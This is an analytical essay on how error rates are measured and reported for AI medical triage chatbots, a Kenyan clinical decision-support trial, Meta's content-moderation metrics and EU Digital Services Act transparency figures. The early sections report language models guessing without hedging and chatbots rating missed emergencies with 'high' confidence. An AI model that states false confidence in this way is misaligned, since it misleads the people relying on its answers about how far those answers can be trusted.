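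The argument proves that ordinary grading rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models results from that grading. OpenAI also has an interest in a measure that favours its newer model. A model that answered nothing would never be wrong, but it would also be useless, and gpt-5-thinking-mini left more than half of the questions unanswered.

Guessing would do less harm if models sounded unsure when they guessed. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), a study of general-purpose models, found that 75 percent of wrong answers contained no hedging. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, 64 percent of the time compared with 40 percent. But hedging was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

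### Tests of triage advice

Nori and colleagues wrote in 2025 that multiple-choice medical tests were already inadequate for evaluating language models. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used. In 2026, researchers tested how well chatbots judge the urgency of a patient's condition.

In February, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published a test of ChatGPT Health, which gives medical advice directly to the public. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the test the product's first independent safety evaluation. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 short patient stories, presented each in 16 versions, and compared the chatbot's advice with the urgency that three physicians had assigned. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports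 that the chatbot did well on moderately urgent cases. It rated 52 percent of emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 65 percent of non-urgent cases as more urgent.

A single accuracy figure would have counted unnecessary advice to see a doctor the same as advice to wait given to someone in danger. The 960 answers are also weaker evidence than they might seem, because they cover only 60 stories, and only some of those were emergencies.

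*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects to how the researchers asked the questions. The chatbot had to reply with one of four letters, using only the information in the message, even if it would normally have asked a question first, as a nurse on a telephone line would when uncertain. The objection is reasonable, so the 52 percent figure may not describe ordinary conversations. It may still be informative about people who send one message and act on the first reply.

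*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (April 2026) also made chatbots choose among four levels after one message, but asked them to explain their choice. The 15 chatbots each assessed 112 cases and underrated 23 emergencies in total. Unless very few of the cases were emergencies, that is a much lower miss rate than ChatGPT Health's. The subject and the instructions differed, so the two results don't show which chatbot is safer.

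The researchers also asked the chatbots how confident they were, and 96 percent of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A hospital whose staff checked only low-confidence answers would have caught none of the missed emergencies.

### One tool in Kenya and several error rates

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. In early 2025 it gave half of these officers AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read their notes during a visit. The tool shows green for no concern, yellow for advice, and red for a serious problem that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

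*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits. Physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the AI tool, and rated each part of the care from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. By this definition, officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

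These percentages describe the change in errors, not how many remained. The study's other figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it. They found an error in 34 percent of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green, compared with 68 percent where it was red. The green light was therefore informative, but an officer who took it to mean that the treatment was right would often have been wrong.

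The result also depended on who did the rating. Physicians found 13 percent fewer treatment errors with the tool, while two OpenAI models that also rated the notes found 19 and 22 percent fewer. When two physicians read the same notes, they agreed on whether there was a treatment error only a little more often than expected by chance, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To their credit, the researchers led with the physicians' smaller figure, even though OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

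A rating based on clinical notes can improve because care improved or because the notes improved. Penda's managers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning still showing, and told each officer how they ranked against colleagues. For officers with the tool, that share fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent. Some of them presumably treated patients better, but an officer could also clear some warnings by writing a fuller note. The managers were in effect using the tool's warnings to measure the quality of care.

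A later randomised trial in the same network measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days in 2025. They counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Family doctors reviewed each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

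| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but plausible results ranged from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer who had the tool.

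The trial confirmed that reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes appropriate when the officer had used the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports this finding in its title and the lack of a clear effect on patients in the line below.

The trial does not rule out a benefit to patients. The researchers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit, and two weeks is too short to see the harm from untreated high blood pressure. Many people who visit a clinic recover whatever treatment they get, which helps explain why physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits when only about 2 percent of patients had a treatment failure.

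The trial's safety figures also depended on the severity threshold. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. It rated 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as plainly so, and was neutral about the other 40. The share of bad advice was 1.1 percent or 4.2 percent, depending on whether the "somewhat" ratings are included.

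## Meta's figures for content moderation

Meta has changed which kind of error its headline figures are about. In 2020 and 2021, when critics accused the company (then called Facebook) of leaving hate speech up, it reported that it had found 94 to 97 percent of the hate speech it removed before any user complained about it. In 2025, after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, concluded that the company was censoring too much, it reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. Neither figure gives the share of rule-breaking posts that the company misses.

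### The proactive rate

The earlier figure, the proactive rate, is the share of removed content that Facebook found before a user reported it. In 2016 the company relied mainly on users' reports, and it then built software to look for hate speech. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, puts the rate at 23.6 percent when the company began publishing it and over 97 percent by 2021.

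The proactive rate is a fair measure of how much a platform depends on complaints. This dependence matters because somebody has to see a post before reporting it, and a hateful post in a group whose members agree with it may never draw a complaint. But the rate is calculated only from posts that the company removed, so it leaves out any post that nobody found.

Zuckerberg confused the two totals when he testified to the Senate in October 2020. According to the Office of Senator Jacky Rosen's *Rosen Transcript Following Questioning of Facebook, Twitter, and Google CEOs*, he said the company had gone from taking down "about 20% of the hate speech on the service" to identifying "about 94% of the hate speech we end up taking down". The first figure is a percentage of all hate speech on the service, while the second is a percentage of only the hate speech Facebook removed. It may have been a slip,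 but a senator could easily have understood that Facebook now caught 94 percent of all hate speech. *A whistleblower's power*, a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, also misdescribes the figure, as the share of the hate speech Facebook finds that it then removes.

### The leaked estimates

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, and her lawyers sent complaints based on them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some of the documents contained employees' estimates of how much hate speech the company acted on.

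Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that in mid-2019 a senior Facebook engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts that generated 2 percent of the views of hate speech on the platform. The engineer doubted that this could soon rise above 10 to 20 percent. The article also reports that in March 2021 another team estimated the share at 3 to 5 percent, and at 0.6 percent for violence and incitement. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes a document estimating that less than 5 percent of all hate speech posted was deleted, which the document called "an optimistic estimate".

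A company can have a proactive rate of 97 percent and still leave most hateful messages up. Suppose people post 100,000 hateful messages in a month and the company removes 4,000 of them, of which its software found 3,880 and users reported 120. The proactive rate is 97 percent because it counts only the messages that were removed, although 96 percent of the hateful messages are still up.

The company can also raise the proactive rate by doing less about users' complaints. The Journal reported that around 2019 Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its software look more successful than it was. The invented numbers below illustrate the effect.

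| | Reviewers act on many complaints | Reviewers act on few |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Removed after software found them | 3,880 | 3,880 |
| Removed after a user reported them | 2,000 | 120 |
| Proactive rate | 66% | 97% |
| Share of hateful posts removed | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The software performs identically in both columns. The proactive rate rises by 31 points because 1,880 more hateful posts stay up.

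The leaked estimates also have problems. Some are shares of views and others are shares of posts. The Journal's figures describe removals by automated systems, so they may leave out posts that software found and a person then removed, which the proactive rate includes. Counting views could also undercount removals by fast software, because a post deleted at once gets no views, unless the employees estimated how many people would otherwise have seen it. A Facebook spokeswoman told the Post that the findings rested on selected documents "devoid of any context". These problems make 3 to 5 percent a rough figure, but they do not bring the share removed anywhere near 97 percent, and Rosen offered no other estimate of that share in his public reply.

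### Prevalence of views

Facebook's preferred measure was prevalence, the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content. Rosen argued that removals were the wrong thing to count. Facebook estimates prevalence by sampling views and having the content labelled. For hate speech, Rosen gave a prevalence of 0.05 percent, or 5 views in 10,000, down by almost half in three quarters.

Rosen had made this argument before the leaks. When the company first published its prevalence figure for hate speech in November 2020, AdExchanger reported that he called prevalence the most important metric because the proactive rate could not show what the company had missed. A month earlier, Zuckerberg had told the Senate that companies should be accountable for how many people see harmful content.

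The measure has advantages. The sample includes posts that no software or user flagged, so missed posts count against the company, much as the Swedish breast screening trial counted cancers that appeared after a clear mammogram. A post that a million people see counts for more than one that nobody sees. Prevalence also reflects reduced distribution, in which the platform shows a post to fewer people because software suspects that it breaks the rules but isn't confident enough to remove it.

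Reduced distribution could explain how Facebook removed so little and still halved the prevalence of hate speech. If removals prevented only 3 to 5 percent of hate speech views, prevalence without removals would have been about 0.053 percent at most, instead of 0.05 percent. Most of the fall must then have come from reduced distribution or from changes in what people posted and looked at. Rosen credited "a significant portion" of the fall to better AI and, in a tweet, the "vast majority" to the company's efforts, but he gave no breakdown.

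A low prevalence is also weak evidence of good moderation. Most of what people look at on Facebook is harmless, so prevalence would be low even if the company removed nothing.

The totals are still large. *Facebook's latest efforts to combat hate speech aren't enough, ADL says* (Abril, 2020) reports an estimate by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, that people could be seeing hate speech on Facebook as many as 10 billion times a week. The League based this on the prevalence Facebook first published, 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views. Halving that prevalence would leave up to about 5 billion views a week. Facebook replied that nobody should use the metric to make assumptions about the average user's experience.

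Meta's figure for how much of what users see is hate speech is an average, which limits what the company can conclude from it about individual users. If 0.05 percent of posts were hate speech, spread at random, someone who looked at 500 posts a week would have a 22 percent chance of seeing some in a week and a 63 percent chance in four weeks. However, hate speech is not spread at random. The average would still be 0.05 percent if one user in a hundred saw it in 4 percent of posts and everyone else saw it in 0.01 percent.

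Testimony in August 2026 suggested that harmful content reaches some groups more than others. Twenty-nine state attorneys general had taken Meta to trial in California over features that they said addicted young users. According to MLex (2026), the jury heard that Instagram showed teenagers content about eating disorders, suicide, bullying and violence at a much higher rate than it showed adults, and that company lawyers had removed these statistics from internal documents. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended Meta's openness. Arturo Béjar, who once led a Facebook user safety team, called Meta's measure of harm "very narrow". According to Tech Brew, he testified that 51 percent of teenagers in his internal surveys reported bad experiences on Instagram.

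Béjar's 51 percent and a prevalence well under 1 percent can both be right. His survey counted people who reported anything they found bad, while prevalence counts only views of content that breaks Meta's rules. A parent would probably learn more from the survey. MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025) quotes a court filing in which the attorneys general complained that Meta promoted one kind of metric "while suppressing an internal survey presenting a conflicting view".

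The jury never decided whether that misled anyone, because the California Attorney General's office (2026) announced a proposed settlement the day after Mosseri testified. A New Mexico jury did find in September that Meta had deceived users about content moderation, but MediaPost's *Jury Finds Meta Deceived Users About Privacy, Content Moderation* (2026) describes a trial mostly about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data.

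Meta has had its metrics reviewed by outsiders more than most companies. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) introduces a review by experts in statistics, criminology and governance, who by Rosen's account broadly agreed with its approach and suggested improvements. The accounting firm EY later audited the figures for the last quarter of 2021. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the auditors conclude that the company calculated them fairly by its own criteria, but warn that other acceptable techniques could give "materially different measurements". The audit is therefore good evidence that Meta calculated its figures correctly, but it doesn't show whether Meta chose the right measures.

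### Wrongful removal becomes the headline error

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and drop some restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. It would focus its moderation software on illegal content and the most serious violations, and rely more on users' reports for lesser ones. Relying more on users' reports meant choosing to lower the proactive rate, which Meta had spent years raising.

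Meta's new headline error figure counted wrongful removals, or false positives. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. It also says that Meta halved mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By August, according to *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the reduction had grown to "more than 75% on a weekly basis".

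Meta published no method for either claim. It did not say how many mistakes it made before or after, or whether it had reduced their number or their share of removals. A company can halve the number of mistakes by removing half as much content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter, and that it acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, called the halving of mistakes "a byproduct of reduced proactive enforcement".

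That is probably only part of the explanation. Meta says it also audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, and gave others more information. With one or two removals in ten wrong, cutting removals at random would lose four to nine correct ones for each mistake avoided, while switching off a detector that is wrong half the time would lose only one.

Meta's figures put mistakes at 10 to 20 percent of removals in December 2024 and about 10 percent in the third quarter of 2025, so their share fell by half at most. For the number of mistakes to fall by 75 percent, removals would also have had to fall by at least half. The comparison is rough because the 75 percent applies only to the United States, the later share is worldwide, and Meta may have treated spam differently in the two estimates. Still, it suggests that much of the improvement came from removing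 less.

### The same mistakes as 0.1 percent and 10 percent

Meta first published worldwide figures for its moderation mistakes in December 2025. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and that Meta removed less than 1 percent of it and incorrectly removed less than 0.1 percent of it. The report also gives what Meta calls enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, as more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram.

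These figures divide the same mistakes by different totals. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. The text of Meta's summary does not include these counts, but they fit its percentages. The calculation below assumes a content total of 200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" would normally mean.

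| | Facebook and Instagram together |
|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 52.7 million, or about 570,000 a day |
| All removals, implied by the precision figures | about 490 million |
| Wrongful removals as a share of removals | about 11% |
| Wrongful removals as a share of all content | about 0.03% |

To Meta's credit, it reported both rates in the same sentence: errors made up about one in ten removals and fewer than one in a thousand pieces of content. But people tend to repeat the smaller rate. Nightingale's full title uses it, and Meta repeats it without the precision figures in the highlights of its next report, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

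Meta removed less than 1 percent of content, so the smaller rate would have been below 1 percent even if every removal had been a mistake. If people doubled the amount of content by posting more holiday photos, and Meta removed none of them, the rate would halve even though moderation had not improved. London's police get a similarly reassuring number when they divide false alerts by the number of faces their cameras scan.

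Precision has since improved on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June 2026. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period."

### How Meta measures precision

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples content it has acted on and has people label each item as breaking the rules or not. Sometimes two people label an item and a third settles any disagreement. Meta then estimates the precision of all its removals, with a 95 percent confidence interval to reflect sampling uncertainty. The samples cover several languages and most types of enforcement. Meta acknowledges that its labellers make mistakes.

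Meta's explanation of precision contains an error. In an example with 98 to 99 percent precision, Meta writes that 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items "were incorrectly identified as violating". It means correctly identified, as it writes further down the page.

Meta's precision figure for a whole platform mostly reflects how well the company handles spam. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but fewer than 10 million pieces of content involving violence and incitement. Suppose Facebook removed 350 million pieces of spam with 91 percent precision and 10 million posts for violence and incitement with 60 percent precision. Its overall precision would still be 90 percent, even though 4 million of those 10 million posts would have been removed by mistake.

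For this reason, Meta estimates precision separately for each type of violation before adding up its false positives. The page on hateful conduct in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives prevalence, removals, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts, but not precision. If Meta published the separate estimates, which it already has to calculate, outsiders would learn much more about speech than they do from the total.

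Precision can't measure missed posts, because the sample contains only content that Meta acted on. Similarly, the Israeli army's reported check of Lavender could not show how many militants the program had missed. Meta's precision figure also leaves out harmless posts that Meta shows to fewer people without removing them, and the people who wrote those posts may never find out.

Precision counts every wrongful removal equally, too. Rosen wrote that removing content too readily could harm people describing their experiences of hate speech or condemning it, and losing such a post is surely worse than losing a harmless advertisement that looks like spam. Meta does weigh errors differently in practice, though the precision figure does not reflect this. Law360's *Meta's Slow Content Reviews Not Biggest Concern, Jury Told* reports that Meta's longtime head of content policy testified in New Mexico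 that leaving some rule-breaking posts up for days during extra review was "less of a concern" than wrongly removing a post by a high-profile account.

### When the reference standard moves

Both precision and prevalence depend on the people who label the samples, and Meta has changed how they work. Meta said the apparent rise in the prevalence of nudity on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025 was due to improved measurement. In the third quarter, the measured prevalence of nudity and violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram, and that of bullying rose on Facebook. Meta attributed these increases largely to better training for reviewers and changes to their workflow. In the fourth quarter, Instagram's figure for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent for the same reasons.

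Small changes in labelling have such large effects because rule-breaking content makes up so little of what people see. Suppose a sample of 100,000 views includes 50 of hate speech. If reviewers recognise all 50 and correctly label 99.95 percent of the harmless views, they will still mark about 50 harmless views as hate speech. Measured prevalence will then be 0.1 percent, double the true figure of 0.05 percent. Instagram's increase in nudity amounts to three or four extra views marked in every 10,000.

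Better training presumably made the labels more accurate, so the newer figures are probably closer to the truth. If so, the older figures, which Meta had used as evidence of progress, were too low. Meta said there was "no actual increase in views of the violating content" in the second quarter. It presumably compared the old labels with the new ones to determine this, and readers would need that comparison to correct the earlier figures.

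AI now helps to do this labelling. Meta announced in March 2026 that it was using AI tools to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. Meta credited large language models it had deployed to close gaps in enforcement. The models may well have reduced prevalence, but the report's key takeaways don't mention the new measurement method, so a reader can't tell how much of the fall came from the change in method.

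An AI model can label a far larger sample than people can, which reduces sampling error, and it doesn't get tired. Meta said in 2025 that language models outperformed people in some policy areas. But if Meta uses the same model, or similar ones, to remove posts and to label the sample, both steps can make the same mistake. A coded insult that the model misses stays up and is then labelled harmless in the sample, so measured prevalence doesn't rise. Meta has not said how similar the two sets of models are or how often people check the AI's labels. Even if those labels matched human reviewers' on 99.9 percent of views, the remaining 0.1 percent would be as large as many of the prevalence figures.

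### Whether more harm stayed up

Meta says its 2025 change included raising the thresholds at which its systems remove content. A higher threshold on an unchanged model produces fewer false positives and more misses. Better models could reduce both, and Meta was improving some of its models at the same time, so data are needed to show how each type of error changed.

Violent and graphic content on Facebook offers the clearest evidence.

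| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes to reviewers' training and workflow |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
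| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Measured prevalence roughly tripled in eighteen months. Meta attributes some of the early increase to its effort to remove less, and says it then took steps to limit the effect. So for this kind of content, fewer wrongful removals came with more missed harm. It is impossible to work out how much more, because changes in labelling and world events affected the later figures.

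The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Meta described most other categories as largely unchanged. For hateful conduct, a steady figure does not show that people saw no more of the content the old rules banned. Meta narrowed those rules in January 2025, and posts that are now allowed do not count towards prevalence, however many people see them. Removing such a post no longer counts as correct, so the meaning of precision changed too.

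Outside evidence points to more abuse, at least against politicians. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a study of almost 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that ran the study, found that abuse tripled after the change. The group used its own definition of abuse, so Meta could not lower the result by relaxing its rules. But American politics also changed in January 2025, when a new president took office, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate that from the effect of moderation. The study also covers only members of Congress, who are unusual targets.

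Some critics relied on the proactive rate. Social Media Today reported that it had fallen by 20 percent for bullying and concluded that more users were seeing rule-breaking content. That may be right, since at least one person has seen any post that Meta removes only after a complaint. But the rate had to fall once Meta decided to wait for reports, and neither this fall nor the rise in 2020 can show how much content Meta misses.

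Meta could answer the question much better with material it probably has. It could mix samples of views from late 2024 and from 2026, and have the same reviewers label each view under both the old and new rules. Comparing the two dates under one set of rules would show whether people were seeing more harmful content, and comparing the two sets of rules on the same views would show how much Meta had reduced its measured prevalence by changing what it prohibits.

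## Error rates required by the EU's Digital Services Act

Meta chose which moderation mistakes to publish figures on, but the EU's Digital Services Act gives platforms less choice. Article 15 requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, report every six months, and Article 42 requires them to break these indicators down by official language.

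### What counts as accuracy

At first, platforms wrote these reports in their own formats. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, which the largest platforms first used for the second half of 2025, in reports due by the end of February 2026. Platforms must now report the accuracy, precision and recall (sensitivity) of each of their automated systems.

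The regulation names these measures but gives no formula for them and does not specify who decides whether a removal was right. Platforms must instead describe their method and justify their choice of indicators. The regulation does not fix the meaning of "error" either. It lists eight indicators that a platform might discuss, including the miss rate and the false positive rate, but only as examples.

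The instructions apply accuracy, precision and recall to "automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the posts that the software missed. Accuracy calculated only from removed content is the same as precision. To report three different numbers, a platform has to include some content that its software did not remove, and the regulation lets the platform choose which.

Some freedom is reasonable, since a video service and a pinboard moderate different things. But a common template is meant to allow comparison, and the first results show that the accuracy figures allow little of it. The template also requires a measure of exposure to illegal or rule-breaking content, similar to Meta's prevalence metric.

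### Eight platforms' figures

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the overall figures that eight platforms reported. This report adds the last column of the table, which can be calculated from accuracy, precision and recall if all three describe the same content, because only one mix of harmless and rule-breaking posts fits a given set of those figures.

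| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested content that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | less than 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3 to 11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | roughly three-quarters |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | none possible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 95 to 98% |
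| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

YouTube's software was 98.9 percent accurate but found about 1 in 670 of the items that broke the rules. Software that removed nothing would have been just as accurate. The 1 in 670 figure, known as recall, may reflect an odd way of counting, for instance if YouTube treated every video that a person removed as a miss for the software. For advertisements, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96 percent.

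Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100 percent because nearly all the posts counted are harmless ones that its software left alone. By Facebook's own figures, the software missed 48 percent of rule-breaking content. TikTok's accuracy figure includes few of these harmless posts, so it is seven points lower than YouTube's, even though TikTok did better on both precision and recall. A regulator who ranked platforms by accuracy would wrongly place TikTok below YouTube.

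Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same content. If 6 percent of removals were wrong, wrongful removals were at most 6 percent of everything tested. If the software missed 5 percent of rule-breaking content, misses were at most 5 percent of everything tested. Total errors would then be at most 11 percent, so accuracy should have been at least 89 percent, not the reported 84 percent. Snap has since released a second version of its *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026), on April 1, which may contain different figures.

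### TikTok's changing definition

TikTok has reported an accuracy figure since 2023, and has changed what it counts as accurate.

| Period | Accuracy figure | Decisions counted as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 94% | Automated removals that users appealed and TikTok did not reverse |
| October to December 2023 | 98.6% | Automated removals and restrictions that were "upheld or maintained" |
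| July to December 2024 | 99.1% | Not explained in TikTok's announcement |
| January to June 2025 | 99.2% | Not explained in TikTok's announcement |
| July to December 2025 | 97.6% | Automated decisions "confirmed as correct" |

The first definition comes from TikTok's *DSA Transparency report September 2023* and the second from its *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023*. The error rate fell from about 6 percent in the first report to 1.4 percent in the second. This could have happened without any improvement in the software, because the word "maintained" seems to cover decisions that nobody appealed, and TikTok had also begun to count restrictions, such as keeping a video out of the main feed.

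In the last quarter of 2023, TikTok removed about 13 million items in the EU and restricted another 60.7 million. It reversed 945,095 decisions, equivalent to 7.3 percent of the removals but only 1.3 percent of removals and restrictions together. These totals include decisions by human moderators, so TikTok did not calculate its own figure this way, but the comparison shows how much the choice of denominator could matter.

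Later figures show a similar gap. The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025) reports that TikTok reinstated almost 1.5 million items after users contested its decisions in the second half of 2024, when its stated accuracy was 99.1 percent. If TikTok removed about as many items in that half-year as in the next, it reversed roughly 5 percent of removals, although its stated error rate was below 1 percent.

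### From 99.2 to 97.6 percent

TikTok's announcement *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2 percent for the first half of 2025. If that rate applied to all the removals, about 222,000 were wrong.

For the second half, Social Media Today (2026) reports about 112 million removals. TikTok said that automated systems handled 93.8 percent of rule-breaking content without human review, and that 97.6 percent of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". These figures imply about 105 million automated removals, of which 2.5 million were wrong, or nearly 14,000 errors a day.

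The estimate could be too low because it covers only removals. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, and these presumably include restrictions as well as removals. If nine in ten of these actions were automated and the same precision held, about 5.6 million automated actions were wrong.

The number of wrong removals thus rose about elevenfold in six months, but TikTok's software may not have got worse. The total for the second half of 2025 included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. If the software was still right about 99.2 percent of 27.8 million removals of the kinds of content counted before, an error rate of about 3 percent on the other 77 million automated removals would bring overall accuracy down to 97.6 percent. That rate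 is plausible for comments, which are short and often sarcastic. Including comments could therefore explain the whole fall in accuracy, but confirming this would require separate figures for comments and videos.

The method of measurement may also have changed. TikTok entered the 97.6 percent as precision in the new template. If the earlier figures counted every unappealed decision as correct, checking the decisions themselves would have exposed more errors, even if the software had not changed.

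It is unclear whether TikTok checked them, because accounts of the report do not explain who confirmed the decisions or how. TikTok's recall is 93.8 percent, exactly the share of rule-breaking content that it said its software handled without human review. This may be a coincidence, and TikTok may have measured recall by having people label a sample of posts, as Meta does to measure precision, since appeals against removals can't reveal what the software missed. But TikTok more likely reused the 93.8 percent share as its recall, in which case the figure leaves out every rule-breaking post that nobody found, as Facebook's proactive rate did.

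TikTok could calculate such a share from its removal records without labelling a sample, so the recall figure is not evidence that "confirmed as correct" means independently checked. If the phrase means only that nobody successfully appealed, the 2.5 million includes only the mistakes that users got reversed, and the real number is higher.

### Why appeals don't give an error rate

Users in the EU have the right to challenge a platform's decision, first with the platform and then with an independent body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. A reversal rate of 30 percent can be consistent with an accuracy above 97 percent because people choose what to appeal. Someone whose harmless holiday video was removed is more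 likely to appeal than someone who knowingly posted a scam.

In the invented example below, a platform makes a million removals and 24,000 of them are wrong, so its precision is 97.6 percent in every column. Only the number of appeals changes, and the platform decides each appeal correctly.

| | Starting point | A third as many appeals | Many more hopeless appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 7,200 | 2,400 | 7,200 |
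| Appeals against correct removals | 21,000 | 7,000 | 100,000 |
| Overturn rate | 26% | 26% | 7% |
| Accuracy, if decisions nobody overturned count as correct | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The overturn rate falls from 26 to 7 percent when more people appeal without good reason. Accuracy calculated from appeals has a more serious problem. It rises when fewer people appeal, so a platform could raise it by hiding the appeal button.

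A low number of appeals is weak evidence that a platform makes few errors. People may not notice that their comment was removed, may not think an appeal is worth the trouble, or may expect to lose. Some platforms may also make appealing too hard. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. Comments probably attract fewer appeals than videos do, so including them in an accuracy figure based on appeals would tend to raise the figure.

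Even a decided appeal is an imperfect test. In a platform's own appeals system, the company reviews its own decisions and may repeat its mistakes. Independent bodies avoid this problem but see a tiny, unusual selection of cases.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* contains the largest set of independent figures here. The centre, one of the bodies certified under the Act, decides whether a platform followed its own rules. Platforms don't have to comply with its decisions.

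| Disputes the centre reviewed | Number | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Reported content that platforms left up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Hate speech complaints among these | 1,433 | 70% |
| Content that platforms removed | 591 | 52% |
| TikTok removals among these | 83 | 49% |
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 49 percent for TikTok's removals can't be compared with its 2.4 percent error rate, because it comes from 83 cases brought by people who thought TikTok was wrong, knew about the centre and filled in its form. Even as an estimate for people like them, the figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

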